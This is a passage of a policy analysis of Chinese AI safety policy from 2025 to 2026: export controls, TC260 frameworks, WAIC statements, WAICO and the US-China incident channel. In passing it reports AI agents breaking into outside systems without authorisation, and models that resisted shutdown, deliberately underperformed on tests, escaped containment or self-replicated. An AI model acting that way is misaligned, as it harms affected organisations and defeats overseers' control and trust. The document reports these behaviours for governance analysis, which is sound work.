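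Like the London thresholds, the ban concerns dangerous abilities. The licensing criteria mostly measure size and success, but a smaller, less popular model could be just as good at hacking. The draft also proposes automatic licences for open-source exports and exempts technology that is already public. If officials grant these licences without testing the models, most open releases could continue without the pause for repairs that the London signatories wanted. Companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since 16 October, although the controls were still a draft, open for comment until 15 November. Concordia AI concluded that the controls were "not the end of open weight".

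### The one-year forecast

The signatories predicted that, on current trends, non-state actors "with minimal capacity" would gain access to certain state-level cyberattack capabilities "within the next year" (by about April 2027). They added that significant damage was likely in the same period. The first prediction could come true without the second, because those actors might not use the capabilities, or might try and fail.

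Similar warnings soon followed the forecast. On 22 June the heads of the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that frontier AI would fundamentally transform offensive cyber capabilities within months. In August more than 100 organisations, including OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote in an open letter that AI-enabled attacks would become far more widespread and sophisticated "in the coming months", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Top tech companies urge global response against AI cyber threats* (2026). These warnings only weakly support the forecast, because they are also predictions and some of the signatories sell AI tools for cyber defence.

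Models that anyone can download provide better evidence on access. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 gave the public capabilities that only closed models had offered a few months earlier, and in August Concordia AI reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold. But general skill at agentic tasks does not show that a model can match a state's hackers, and Axios compared GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.8, not with Anthropic's restricted Mythos model. A large model also needs expensive computers, though an attacker can rent them. "Minimal capacity" is therefore a demanding condition, and the signatories did not define "state-level" either, so it will be hard to say exactly when the forecast has come true.

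In the most dramatic cyber incidents of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and the Australian Medicare portal, and Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to three organisations during tests. These were not attacks by non-state actors in this sense, because no malicious person had told the models to do it and they were running inside two of the best-equipped AI companies in the world. The accidents are good evidence that models can break into real systems, which makes the forecast more plausible, but they do not show that a person with little skill or money can obtain such a model and direct it at a target.

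The most recent official assessment of deliberate attacks comes from the NCSC's annual report in November. The agency's head, Richard Horne, said criminals and hostile states were increasingly using AI to expand their operations. The agency expected AI-enabled attacks on critical infrastructure in Britain by 2028, according to *Китай обвинил Великобританию в попытке подавить развитие ИИ* in the Russian magazine Profile. Horne also mentioned attacks on refrigeration systems that had thawed food, though it is unclear whether the attackers had used AI. The agency's forecast puts serious damage later than the London declaration's does, and it includes attacks by states.

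By December 2026, with four months of the forecast period left, the prediction about access looked fairly likely to come true on time, at least for some capabilities. The prediction about significant damage was still unconfirmed, and it was unclear whether any unskilled attacker had yet used AI to do something only a state could have done before.

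## July 2025 to December 2026: official Chinese policy after the Shanghai statement

The scientists' Shanghai meeting ended on 25 July 2025. The next day, WAIC opened there and China released its Global AI Governance Action Plan. Over the following sixteen months, Chinese leaders spoke publicly about AI risk more often, and in September 2026 they agreed with the United States to set up a channel for AI incidents. These steps placed almost no new legal duties on Chinese developers.

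### The action plan and Li Qiang's speech

Premier Li Qiang told the 2025 conference that countries should form a global AI governance framework with broad consensus "as soon as possible", in the translation MIRI quotes. He also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. The action plan calls for "a widely recognized safety governance framework" and mentions emergency response. Like the 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, the plan is a diplomatic proposal without legal force.

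Safety does not seem to have been the plan's main selling point. The Shanghai government's summary, *Key global AI governance initiatives unveiled at WAIC 2025* (2025), describes a roadmap for openly sharing AI technologies, experimenting boldly, transferring technology and making regulation compatible across countries. It does not mention emergencies or loss of control. A short summary has to leave things out, but the government evidently thought foreign readers would care more about access to AI than about its dangers.

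The opening ceremony did include an "early warning" system called MAZU. It uses AI to warn cities about storms and other natural hazards, not to monitor AI systems.

That afternoon, CnAISDA, the coalition of Chinese AI safety institutes, held its own public session on frontier risks at the conference. The speakers included a deputy mayor of Shanghai and the head of a centre under the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning ministry. Four Turing Award winners attended, including the IDAIS signatories Yao, Hinton and Bengio. CAICT presented the revised safety commitments for Chinese companies. The commitments remained voluntary, but according to IT之家, CAICT planned to promote them through disclosure and testing.

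### The AI Safety Governance Framework, versions 2.0 and 3.0

The most detailed official text on dangerous AI is the AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, adopted the second version on 15 September 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted the Artificial Intelligence Safety Governance Framework*. CNCERT, the national computer emergency response centre, organised the drafting under the guidance of the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. Like the first version, the second is guidance rather than law. The announcement, reproduced in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, describes it as a technical document.

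The framework could still have considerable influence, because the people who would draft compulsory rules have, in effect, already agreed on a list of risks. Carnegie Endowment researchers point out that the acknowledgments name China's most influential technical organisations close to government, along with leading laboratories, universities and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei. They suggest that the framework may become a foundation for future policy.

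Loss of control became more prominent on that list. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) found growing concern in version 2.0 about both loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. The concern about open-source models is notable because China's leaders promote open source. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) finds two routes to catastrophe in the framework: AI giving malicious people the knowledge to build weapons of mass destruction, and loss of control, a risk the first version had also covered.

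The framework calls for "consensus-based guidelines for addressing catastrophic risks of AI". The phrase is unusually direct for an official Chinese document, but somebody still has to write the guidelines. The first version of the framework, in 2024, recommended emergency plans and drills. For those to work in a catastrophe, the guidelines would have to define what counts as a catastrophe and who takes charge.

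China could build its emergency arrangements for AI on the unified system it has had since the early 2000s, known as "One Plan, Three Systems". The plan is a set of emergency plans at every level of government, and the three systems are the institutions, procedures and laws for carrying them out. The system divides emergency management into four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring and warning, response and rescue, and recovery. Papernotes' *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, a summary of the same paper, notes that the first two phases still lack concrete technical methods for AI.

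That is a serious gap, because the later phases depend on the earlier ones. Officials who know how to close a factory or cut off a network could presumably do the same to a data centre, but somebody first has to warn them. CNCERT already handles cyber incidents and would be an obvious place to send the warning, though a technical document cannot give it the power to demand one.

The Chinese authorities released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026. The next day, the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said it updated the classification of AI safety risks and recommended improvements to technical safeguards and governance, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). He did not mention incident reports or emergency plans in his summary. There is also no sign that the new version has more legal force than the earlier two.

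Guo brought up the framework when asked about AI researchers in the United States who had warned that the technology might kill everyone. He said governments should "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control", and that no country or company could find effective solutions alone. President Trump was calling such warnings a scam that week, so Beijing looked better by comparison. The framework gave Guo something to cite, and technical guidance can serve that purpose even if no company changes its behaviour.

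### What Chinese law requires

The binding rules were much less ambitious. Papernotes names two existing texts, the 2023 regulation on generative AI and the national standard GB/T 45654-2025 on the security of generative AI services. Both deal mainly with content and the general security of services, and neither systematically covers loss of control or weapons of mass destruction. GB/T standards are recommended, so this one is not compulsory by itself.

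Two broader sets of rules come a little closer. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to stronger monitoring and assessment of AI risks but does not specify what frontier developers must do. Separate rules, in force since November 2025, require network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours. If an AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's network, the hospital would presumably have to report the damage. But a laboratory probably would not have to report that its model had hidden dangerous abilities from testers if no network was harmed.

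The draft export controls of October 2026 would not apply to a dangerous model that a company kept in China.

In late 2026, as in June 2025, a Chinese developer that lost control of a model would apparently have had no specific duty to tell the authorities unless the model had also caused a reportable cyber incident. Regulators could call the company and give it orders, and few Chinese companies would refuse, but this informal power would help only after an official had learned that something was wrong.

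### Xi's keynote at WAIC 2026

Li Qiang addressed the conference in 2025. On 17 July 2026, Xi Jinping gave the keynote himself, in front of the president of Kazakhstan, the prime ministers of Cambodia and Thailand, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres. Five central ministries, including those for foreign affairs and industry, organised the event with the Shanghai government, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

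The second of Xi's four points was about safety. In the official English version, *Full text* (Xi, 2026), he said that countries should put in place "laws and regulations, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems" to prevent abuse and malicious use and to "ensure that AI is always under human control". Near the end he added that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control".

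He had used most of this language at the Politburo study session of April 2025, when he told Chinese officials what to build at home. In Shanghai he recommended the same arrangements to the whole world.

What he meant by loss of control is less certain. He may have meant that an AI system could escape the people running it, or that the technology as a whole might develop faster than governments could manage. The surrounding sentences, on the "staggering speed" of AI and the need for effective oversight, fit the second reading at least as well. Both readings support more regulation, but only the first would require plans to shut down a particular system.

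Immediately after his remark about human control, Xi said countries should "jointly oppose overstretching the national security concept" in AI. He did not name the United States, but Chinese officials routinely make this complaint about American chip controls. His statement means that China wants to cooperate on safety but does not accept safety as a reason to restrict its access to technology.

His concrete promises were all about development. Over five years, China would offer developing countries 5,000 places in AI training programmes and seminars, open application centres with six regional groups, and give 30 countries access to the MAZU weather warnings. For AI emergencies, he announced nothing comparable, such as a contact point, a joint exercise or a fund for safety research. Officials and foreign governments can learn from the speech what China's leader is willing to endorse, but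 it set them no legal obligations or deadlines.

### The chair's statement

The hosts closed the conference with a 15-point statement, which appears in full in Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026). A chair's statement is a weak diplomatic instrument because the host issues it in its own name, usually because that is much easier than negotiating a text for every delegation to sign. Representatives of more than 100 countries and international organisations attended the Shanghai conference, but this does not show that they accepted each point.

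Four of the points deal with dangerous AI.

| Point | Main request | Who should act | The danger in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Laws, "technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response systems" | Unspecified ("we") | AI security risks in general; abuse; loss of human control |
| 8 | Prudent research, "necessary guardrails" and safe deployment of frontier models | "Global leading AI enterprises" | Threats to finance, electricity, telecommunications and transport |
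| 9 | Clear limits on what AI agents may decide and do, with tracing and risk alerts | Unspecified | Agents that exceed their authority |
| 10 | "Crisis management and emergency response mechanisms on a global scale" | Unspecified ("we") | Terrorists, extremists and transnational organised criminals |

Point 7 repeats Xi's formula almost word for word, so it isn't independent evidence that other governments share his view. It is also just as vague about which dangers officials should monitor.

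Point 8 is more specific and, in its way, bolder. The Chinese chair asked leading companies everywhere, including American ones, to be careful with their most advanced research, three months after Anthropic had restricted its Mythos model because of its hacking abilities. The list of threatened industries shows that the hosts were thinking mainly about cyberattacks. But they did not ask governments to make guardrails compulsory or to check whether they work. A separate point in favour of open source calls for respect for the "independent choices of enterprises", which a company that published a powerful model could quote in its defence.

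Point 10 contains the strongest emergency language in any of these Chinese texts, because the mechanisms would be global. But the sentence begins with the misuse of AI by terrorists, extremist forces and criminal groups, so the most natural reading is that the crisis arrangements are for attacks by such people. They would not obviously cover an AI system that escaped its developer without any criminal's help.

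Point 10 can be read more generously. A working global mechanism for AI-enabled attacks would need contact points, a way to share technical warnings and people who could interpret them, and governments could use all of these in other emergencies. Victims often cannot tell at first whether a criminal, a foreign state or a malfunctioning agent has broken into their network. Negotiators who wanted to cover runaway systems could start from point 10, but they would have to argue for the extension. The statement does not specify who would run the mechanisms or when.

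Point 9, on agents, seems the most practically relevant to loss of control. Tracing what an agent has done and raising an alert when it exceeds its limits would have been useful in the OpenAI incidents that summer. But the point is a design principle for products, and the hosts did not require companies to report alerts to anyone outside the company.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

During the conference, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), headquartered in Shanghai. Li Qiang had proposed it a year earlier, and Xi promoted it at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit that autumn. In June 2026, Foreign Minister Wang Yi said that China was speeding up preparations and welcomed everyone to join, as Zhao (2026) reported in *China welcomes wider participation in global AI cooperation body*.

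WAICO has the firmest legal form of any initiative in this period, because governments signed an agreement to create a permanent organisation. The chair's statement calls it the first intergovernmental organisation devoted to AI. Its purpose is to "bridge the AI divide" by helping countries of the Global South develop AI and strengthen their capacity in "innovation, application and governance". It will respect national sovereignty, work by consultation and be open to all states.

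This description does not list safety, incidents or emergencies among WAICO's aims. "Governance" is broad enough that WAICO could train, say, a Cambodian regulator to test models or handle an incident report. But the description does not assign it to collect warnings, set common standards for dangerous capabilities or coordinate a response. The emphasis on sovereignty also makes WAICO unlikely to inspect laboratories.

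This probably reflects what many governments want. Before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, the organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group that put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. A country without the computers or engineers to use AI has little reason to join an organisation devoted to the risks of models it cannot build. Offering training and technology is also a much better way for China to win members than offering audits.

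China's main offer on testing that month came from CAICT, which launched an initiative at a UN-affiliated summit in Geneva inviting organisations around the world to pool their methods and resources for evaluating large models. Such cooperation could eventually help countries agree on what counts as a dangerous test result, but CAICT is a research institute and its invitation does not commit any government.

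Tanner and colleagues see WAICO as an attempt to build an alternative structure for governing AI. Chinese officials insist that the United Nations should remain the main channel, and the chair's statement supports the UN's dialogue and scientific panel. The two positions are compatible as long as WAICO concentrates on development and leaves global rules to the UN. They will be harder to reconcile if WAICO begins to write rules for its members.

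### The American talks and the incident channel

The most practical step towards emergency preparedness came from talks with the United States. The two governments had discussed AI risk in Geneva in May 2024, when Joe Biden was president. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to a new round of government talks on AI safety. Chow (2026) wrote in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that few details had emerged two months after the summit.

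Chow also reported an unusually frank argument for the talks from Jeannette Chu, a former American export control official in Beijing. She said that dialogue showed Washington where China was going with AI, including its failures and vulnerabilities, and that the United States would be less able to exploit these without dialogue. Her argument may persuade sceptics in Washington that the talks are worthwhile, but it also gives Chinese officials a good reason to say little, because an honest account of any loss of control over a model at a Chinese laboratory would reveal such weaknesses.

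The first session took place in September, during the eighth round of the two countries' trade talks. On 24 September the Chinese commerce ministry described it as their first dialogue on AI under the economic and trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The ministry did not disclose what the two sides discussed.

Xi was in Washington that week on a state visit. On 25 September the White House announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The Chinese government published its own account the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which are nearly identical. The announcement is a political understanding between the two leaders and is not backed by a treaty.

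| Question | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| What is the dialogue called? | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| When is the next exchange? | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| What is the channel for? | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |
| Do both sides accept the term "super intelligence"? | The two leaders agreed to use it | China "respects the US side's wording" |

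The dispute over the name matters less than it may seem. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" for the same technology. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported the White House's claim that the leaders had agreed on the term. The Chinese foreign ministry's polite non-answer in the table comes from Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The term could cause some confusion because many researchers use "superintelligence" only for systems far more capable than people. An American official who understood it that way might think that no superintelligence incident had ever happened, but the White House does not seem to use it in that sense.

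Both governments' texts leave out the details that would decide whether the channel works, including who would answer a call. InfoCom noted that the White House gave no starting date and did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what information each side would share.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the preparations on the American side. A presidential order in June 2026 had given the Treasury a leading role in the security of frontier models. On the Chinese side, the commerce ministry runs the trade mechanism, the foreign ministry speaks for the dialogue, and the internet regulator has the technical staff. It is unclear which of them an American official would call in an emergency.

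Bessent has given the best indication of what the talks might cover. He mentioned procedures for critical threats such as autonomous agents that nobody can control, and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors, according to Yeni Safak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. In a speech in New York on 10 November, he said the channel would let either side promptly warn the other about serious incidents. He also expected the two governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". The quotation comes from *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

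Bessent was speaking about expectations. He said the two countries were still establishing the channel, which suggests that it was not yet operating seven weeks after the announcement.

On 28 September a journalist had asked Guo Jiakun whether talks between two countries could be enough to govern AI globally. Guo answered that China wanted the UN to be the main channel but was willing to continue the exchanges with Washington, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). The bilateral talks would let China deal with the only country whose models rival its own, while at the UN it would have support from many more countries.

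### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at the APEC summit in Shenzhen. Bessent had said the meeting would advance the new dialogue, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). The meeting lasted about an hour and covered AI, trade, Taiwan, energy and Iran.

The Chinese readout includes one sentence on AI from Xi, who said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination, guard against AI safety risks, and keep AI under human control at all times (确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下). The Chinese term for "super intelligence" (超级智能) appears only in the readout's account of Trump's remarks, which lists it as an area for more cooperation, between energy and a general remark about fairness. The readout does not mention the incident channel or a session of the dialogue.

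The American accounts were more dramatic and varied with the speaker. Trump told NBC that he and Xi both thought some minimum limits on AI would be good. When asked what the minimum was, he said they had not discussed definitions, as 張 (2026) reported in *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*. The next day, at the White House, he announced that the two countries would set "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that he gave no details of their content, timing or application.

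Bessent was more specific that day, telling CNBC that the leaders had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) has a fuller quotation, in which he added that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".

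If Bessent's account is accurate, the agreement would go well beyond the understanding of November 2024, when Xi and Biden agreed only that AI should not control nuclear weapons. His account is plausible, since China's UN ambassador spoke against autonomous killing machines in 2023. But the Chinese readout mentions human control only in general terms and never refers to the armed forces. Until Beijing confirms the agreement, it is safer to treat the account as Bessent's interpretation of the conversation. Even if he is right, the two armed forces would need to agree on what counts as a "major" action and how closely a person must be involved.

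Trump's position on regulation was also unclear. At the same summit he rejected any "globalist" regulation of the technology, according to Interfax-Ukraine. That is consistent with guardrails set only by the US and China, but not with China's preference for rules under the UN. Relations over technology were also worsening. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

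The two presidents talked about AI in November, and the American side may regard this as the exchange due that month. Neither the Chinese readout nor the remarks by Trump and Bessent mention a separate meeting of officials. By contrast, the Chinese commerce ministry announced on 19 November that the new Board of Trade had first met by video six days earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. If officials had held a formal session on AI by then, there would have been little reason to keep quiet about it.

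The known results on AI were therefore a shared phrase about human control, a promise of guardrails and a disputed point about weapons. The two leaders also agreed to write an action plan for their overall relationship. The plan could set a starting date for the incident channel and name a contact on each side. Their next chance to discuss it was the G20 summit in Miami in December.

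## How much the statements have influenced Chinese policy

Chinese leaders now call for warning systems, emergency response and human control of AI, much as the IDAIS signatories do, but this similarity does not show that the signatories influenced them. Officials may have taken ideas from the signatories, reached them independently, or welcomed famous scientists because their presence made existing policy look better.

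Four tests help distinguish these possibilities. First, the official text has to come later than the statement that supposedly inspired it. Second, it should contain wording or an idea distinctive to the statements, because general wishes such as keeping AI under human control were common before the scientists met. Third, there should be a known way for the statement to have reached the people drafting the text, such as a signatory who advised them. Fourth, the state should have accepted a disadvantage it would otherwise have avoided, such as slower releases by its own companies.

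If a policy passes the tests of timing, wording and channel, the officials probably got an idea from the scientists. The cost test measures how much the officials care, and a policy could be expensive even if IDAIS had no influence on it.

The dates rule out some apparent examples of influence. Zhang Jun's call for warning and response mechanisms and China's Global AI Governance Initiative both came before the first IDAIS statement. TC260's first AI Safety Governance Framework appeared the day after the Venice meeting ended, too soon to be a response to it.

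### The demands and their official counterparts

The table covers nine demands from the five statements. "Frontier risks" here means loss of control, help with weapons of mass destruction, and large-scale cyberattacks that highly capable models make possible.

| Demand | Nearest Chinese counterpart | Form | Covers frontier risks? | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red lines | Draft ban on exporting AI that copies itself, escapes test environments or is very good at hacking (October 2026) | Binding rule, still in draft | Yes, but only for exports | Timing; wording in part; possibly cost |
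| Model registration | Registration and testing of public-facing models | Binding rule | No, mainly content | Cost, but for the sake of content control |
| Incident reporting | Duty to report serious cyber incidents; TC260's AI emergency guidelines (both 2025) | Binding rule for cyber incidents; guidance for AI incidents | No, mainly content, data and ordinary cybersecurity | Timing |
| Tripwires | Automated alerts in the same guidelines | Guidance | No, mainly ordinary cybersecurity | Timing |
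| Contingency plan | Company plans and drills in the guidelines; global crisis mechanisms in the 2026 WAIC chair's statement | Guidance; speech | Partly: the chair's statement covers misuse by terrorists and criminals | Timing |
| International body | Support for a UN institution (2023); the World AI Cooperation Organization (2026) | Speech; binding agreement | Not specifically | Timing, for the 2026 organisation only |
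| Safety case | None; companies must only assess their services, mainly for content | None | No | None |
| Independent audit | CAICT's safety assessments of companies that register for them | Guidance | Partly, mainly hacking with coding models | Timing; channel |
| One third of research budgets for safety | None | None | No | None |

No demand passes all four tests. The draft export ban comes closest in wording, since two of the five Beijing red lines concern self-copying and autonomous cyberattacks. But no signatory is known to have worked on it, and by 2026 the commerce ministry could have drawn the same concerns from many other sources. For example, a 2025 paper from the Shanghai AI Laboratory reported that over half of 21 tested models showed a tendency towards uncontrolled self-replication, according to Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China. The ban would also keep valuable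 technology in China, so it is hard to tell whether the government would see it as a sacrifice.

Registration is the demand China had come closest to meeting before any of the statements were signed. Most new public-facing models in China must be registered and pass a series of tests before release, mainly to control their political content. China already had a version of this rule when the Ditchley signatories asked governments to require registration in 2023, so the Chinese participants may have been recommending a familiar policy for a new purpose.

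TC260's emergency guidelines look most like the Venice proposal. The guidelines, released on 22 September 2025, cover companies' response teams, training, drills, monitoring, containment and reports to regulators. But the incidents they classify are harmful content, data leaks and attacks on AI systems. One example at the most serious of the four levels is large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security. The guidelines do not mention loss of control.

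Concordia AI notes that the guidelines closely follow China's existing standards for cybersecurity incidents and that Xi Jinping had called for emergency response to AI in April. These two facts are enough to explain the text without the Venice statement. The guidelines could still help in an emergency involving frontier AI, because a company with a trained response team and a regulator's phone number is better prepared for any incident.

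The closest thing to an audit is CAICT's testing programme, which ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes as open to Chinese companies that register. CAICT employs two signatories of the Shanghai statement, Wei Kai and Hu Naying, so the statement could plausibly have influenced the programme. However, the Venice signatories wanted auditors to have access to a developer's staff and records, and a company that expects a bad result can decline to register.

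### Where the shared phrases came from

The best-documented case of a scientist's phrase reaching Xi predates IDAIS. In September 2021, Xue Lan's expert committee published ethical norms that included a call to "ensure that AI is always under human control". Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative used almost the same words two years later. Sheehan (2024), in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, describes how the phrase rose from one ministry's non-binding document to a principle of the top leadership.

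The norms meet the criteria for timing, wording and channel. But Xue was working for an official advisory committee more than two years before he signed his first IDAIS statement. The example is good evidence that a scholar like Xue can influence policy, but it provides no evidence that the dialogues helped him.

The title of the Venice statement has a similar history. In July 2024, two months before the Venice meeting, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a group of policy advisers released a report on "AI Safety as Global Public Goods". Xue was the lead drafter, according to Singer and colleagues. The report asked governments to fund and widely share risk assessment tools and other results of safety research. Xue and the other Venice signatories then used nearly the same title for a much broader proposal. Here the idea seems to have moved from a state-backed Chinese laboratory into an IDAIS statement.

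The phrase "early warning thresholds" is the best candidate for language that passed from the statements into Chinese policy. CnAISDA, which several Venice signatories helped to build, took it up in the English version of its launch document, which calls for governments and scientists to "set early warning thresholds" for catastrophic systems. The Chinese version has only 进行预警, which means "give early warning". It does mention red lines (红线), but an official who read it would not learn that a particular test result should trigger a response.

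Deception, the subject of the Shanghai statement, also became more prominent in official guidance. MIRI points out that version 3.0 of TC260's framework, from September 2026, lists deception and autonomous disobedience among the risks of models. The framework also covers industry reports of systems that resisted shutdown, deliberately did badly on tests or broke out of containment. TC260 may have learned of these behaviors from Chinese scientists, but developers and researchers had published many of the findings, so the committee did not need IDAIS to find them.

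### How expert advice reaches officials

Scholars have more access to policymaking in China than in the United States. Sheehan explains that academics make up most of the Chinese government's advisory bodies and that officials consult them on new policy, whereas company executives dominate the American debate. An earlier study for the Carnegie Endowment traced the concepts in China's first rules on algorithms and generative AI to the academics, bureaucrats and journalists who had shaped them. It would therefore be normal for scientists to influence a Chinese rule on AI emergencies. But a central aim of those earlier rules was to control information, which the party wanted anyway.

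Advisory posts are the most direct channel to policymakers. Xue advises the State Council, and Zeng Yi sits on the national committee for AI governance. Such advice is confidential, so outsiders usually see only the resulting policy. Scientists can also be heard without IDAIS. Gao Wen of Peking University, who appears not to have signed any of the statements, led a Politburo study session on AI in 2018. In 2021 he co-wrote a paper arguing that, without countermeasures, a self-improving AI would inevitably lead to catastrophe.

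Drafting work leaves more of a public record, and CAICT's record weakens the case that the statements influenced policy. In November 2025, four months after its employees Wei and Hu signed a statement warning that advanced AI might escape human control, CAICT published a 58-page safety report. According to AI Safety in China, the report ranked loss of control as a "medium-low priority". CAICT considered the potential harm very severe but unlikely in the near term, and recommended long-term monitoring. It is unclear whether Wei or Hu worked on the report, but their signatures evidently did not commit CAICT to the statement's position.

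The same report included tests of 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai. People without expertise got functional attack code in about a third of attempts. CAICT rated two models high risk and nine medium risk. So CAICT does test for some of the dangers in the IDAIS statements, particularly those close to its usual cybersecurity work.

TC260's working group on AI safety may become a better channel, since Zhou Bowen chairs it and Wei is a vice-chair. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a May 2026 interview, Sheehan said he was watching technical standards most closely. The committee's early work on AI agents is mostly about data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread from one system to another. It also includes measures to limit agents' autonomy and let people intervene, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI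 agent threats*, from AI Safety in China. TC260 plans six priority standards on agents over the next year or two. If these require a developer to stop an agent after a specified warning sign, China will have something close to a tripwire.

Zeng has also worked through the World Internet Conference, organised by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main AI regulator. A report he co-led there in November 2025 proposed international emergency protocols for suspending risky experiments and halting model deployment, which is very close to what the Venice statement proposed. But the official accounts of the opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI and did not address its safety. Concordia AI concluded that experts, not yet political leaders, were driving the conference's discussion of frontier risks.

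The briefings after the Beijing and Shanghai meetings show that signatories had access to officials. But outsiders have no list of those officials, so they cannot check what the officials drafted afterwards, and Zhang Ya-Qin's claim that the Chinese government drew on the statements still has no independent support.

Xi wrote to Andrew Yao in June 2024, a month before the Third Plenum called for a system to supervise AI safety. The letter is weaker evidence of influence than the timing may suggest. Singer and colleagues describe it as praise for Yao's scientific work, so it doesn't show that Xi approves of his views on extinction. It probably did help Yao, because a scientist whom the president has publicly praised can give alarming speeches with less risk to his position, and officials have more reason to respond to him.

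In late 2025 Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, cited warnings from leading AI scientists to argue that the State Council should have legal authority to suspend AI development that posed an existential risk. His proposal has not been adopted. The government had announced plans for an AI law in 2023, but later legislative plans were vaguer, and Zhou admitted that Chinese lawyers disagreed about whether the country needed one. According to AI Safety in China, Zhang Linghan, who led a rival draft, maintains that legislators have not given up on an AI law and are adding AI provisions to other laws. The amended Cybersecurity Law, which includes an article on AI, is consistent with her account.

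### Evidence that the scientists were heard

In August 2024 The Economist asked in a headline whether Xi was an "AI doomer", and described a group of elite scientists, with Yao the most prominent, who had influence with the party. Sheehan argued the case more carefully that month, writing that some leading Chinese scientists had begun to discuss catastrophic risks around 2020 and that the discussion grew quickly after ChatGPT appeared. Scientists have a strong voice in Chinese policy, Sheehan argued, and the government's own statements on AI safety then became clearer and stronger.

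This account is plausible, but it rests mainly on the order of events and on how advice usually works in China. Sheehan also noted that China had other reasons to sign the Bletchley Declaration, including its fear that other countries would write the rules without it.

His reading of the Third Plenum decision is more persuasive. The party grouped AI safety with other threats to public safety and dealt with AI-generated content in a separate section. So the leadership apparently had large-scale physical or social dangers in mind, and the scientists had been describing AI as that kind of danger. Singer and colleagues go further and suggest that the CnAISDA group may have influenced Xi's thinking before the Politburo session of April 2025.

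MIRI's memo, updated in October 2026, presents remarks by Xi and other officials alongside warnings from Yao, Zeng and Xue. It shows that officials and scientists have expressed some of the same concerns, but MIRI does not try to trace any official's remarks to a scientist.

Concordia AI provides the most detailed record of Chinese policy on frontier risks. In September 2026, it reported that China's AI regulator had raised both loss of control and the use of AI in biology. Concordia AI's head, Brian Tse, is an IDAIS signatory, so the organization has some interest in finding that the statements influence Chinese officials. But its reports often include evidence against this, such as CAICT's low ranking of loss of control.

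The timing of TC260's warning about loss of control is perhaps the best argument that experts in general influenced policy. When TC260 issued the warning in September 2024, no loss-of-control incident had occurred, and Chinese companies had no commercial reason to want the warning in an official document. Somebody who took the scientific arguments seriously must have persuaded the drafters to include it. That person could have been an IDAIS signatory, but by then a drafter could have met the same arguments in the Bletchley Declaration, in Western research or at conferences in Beijing.

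Sheehan's account of what happened next suggests that advice might matter most while policy is still unsettled. In September 2025 he asked people involved in the second version of the framework what the new language on safety meant. They said that safety was on the agenda but that they did not yet know what they thought about it. *From Geneva* (2026), Brookings' commentary on its own dialogue with Tsinghua University, argues that unofficial talks are useful for exploring such subjects before governments have settled their positions. Chinese policy on frontier AI seems to have been unsettled for most of the IDAIS years.

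### Other explanations for the policy

Kyle Chan, who writes about Chinese technology policy, argued in September 2026 that Western safety experts wrongly assume that China shares their fears. Chinese companies have limited computing power and think that runaway self-improvement is a long way off, and policymakers seem to agree. Officials worry more that AI will produce deepfakes of leaders, contradict the official position on Taiwan, make users psychologically dependent or help start a mass movement against the party. Most of China's AI rules address such dangers.

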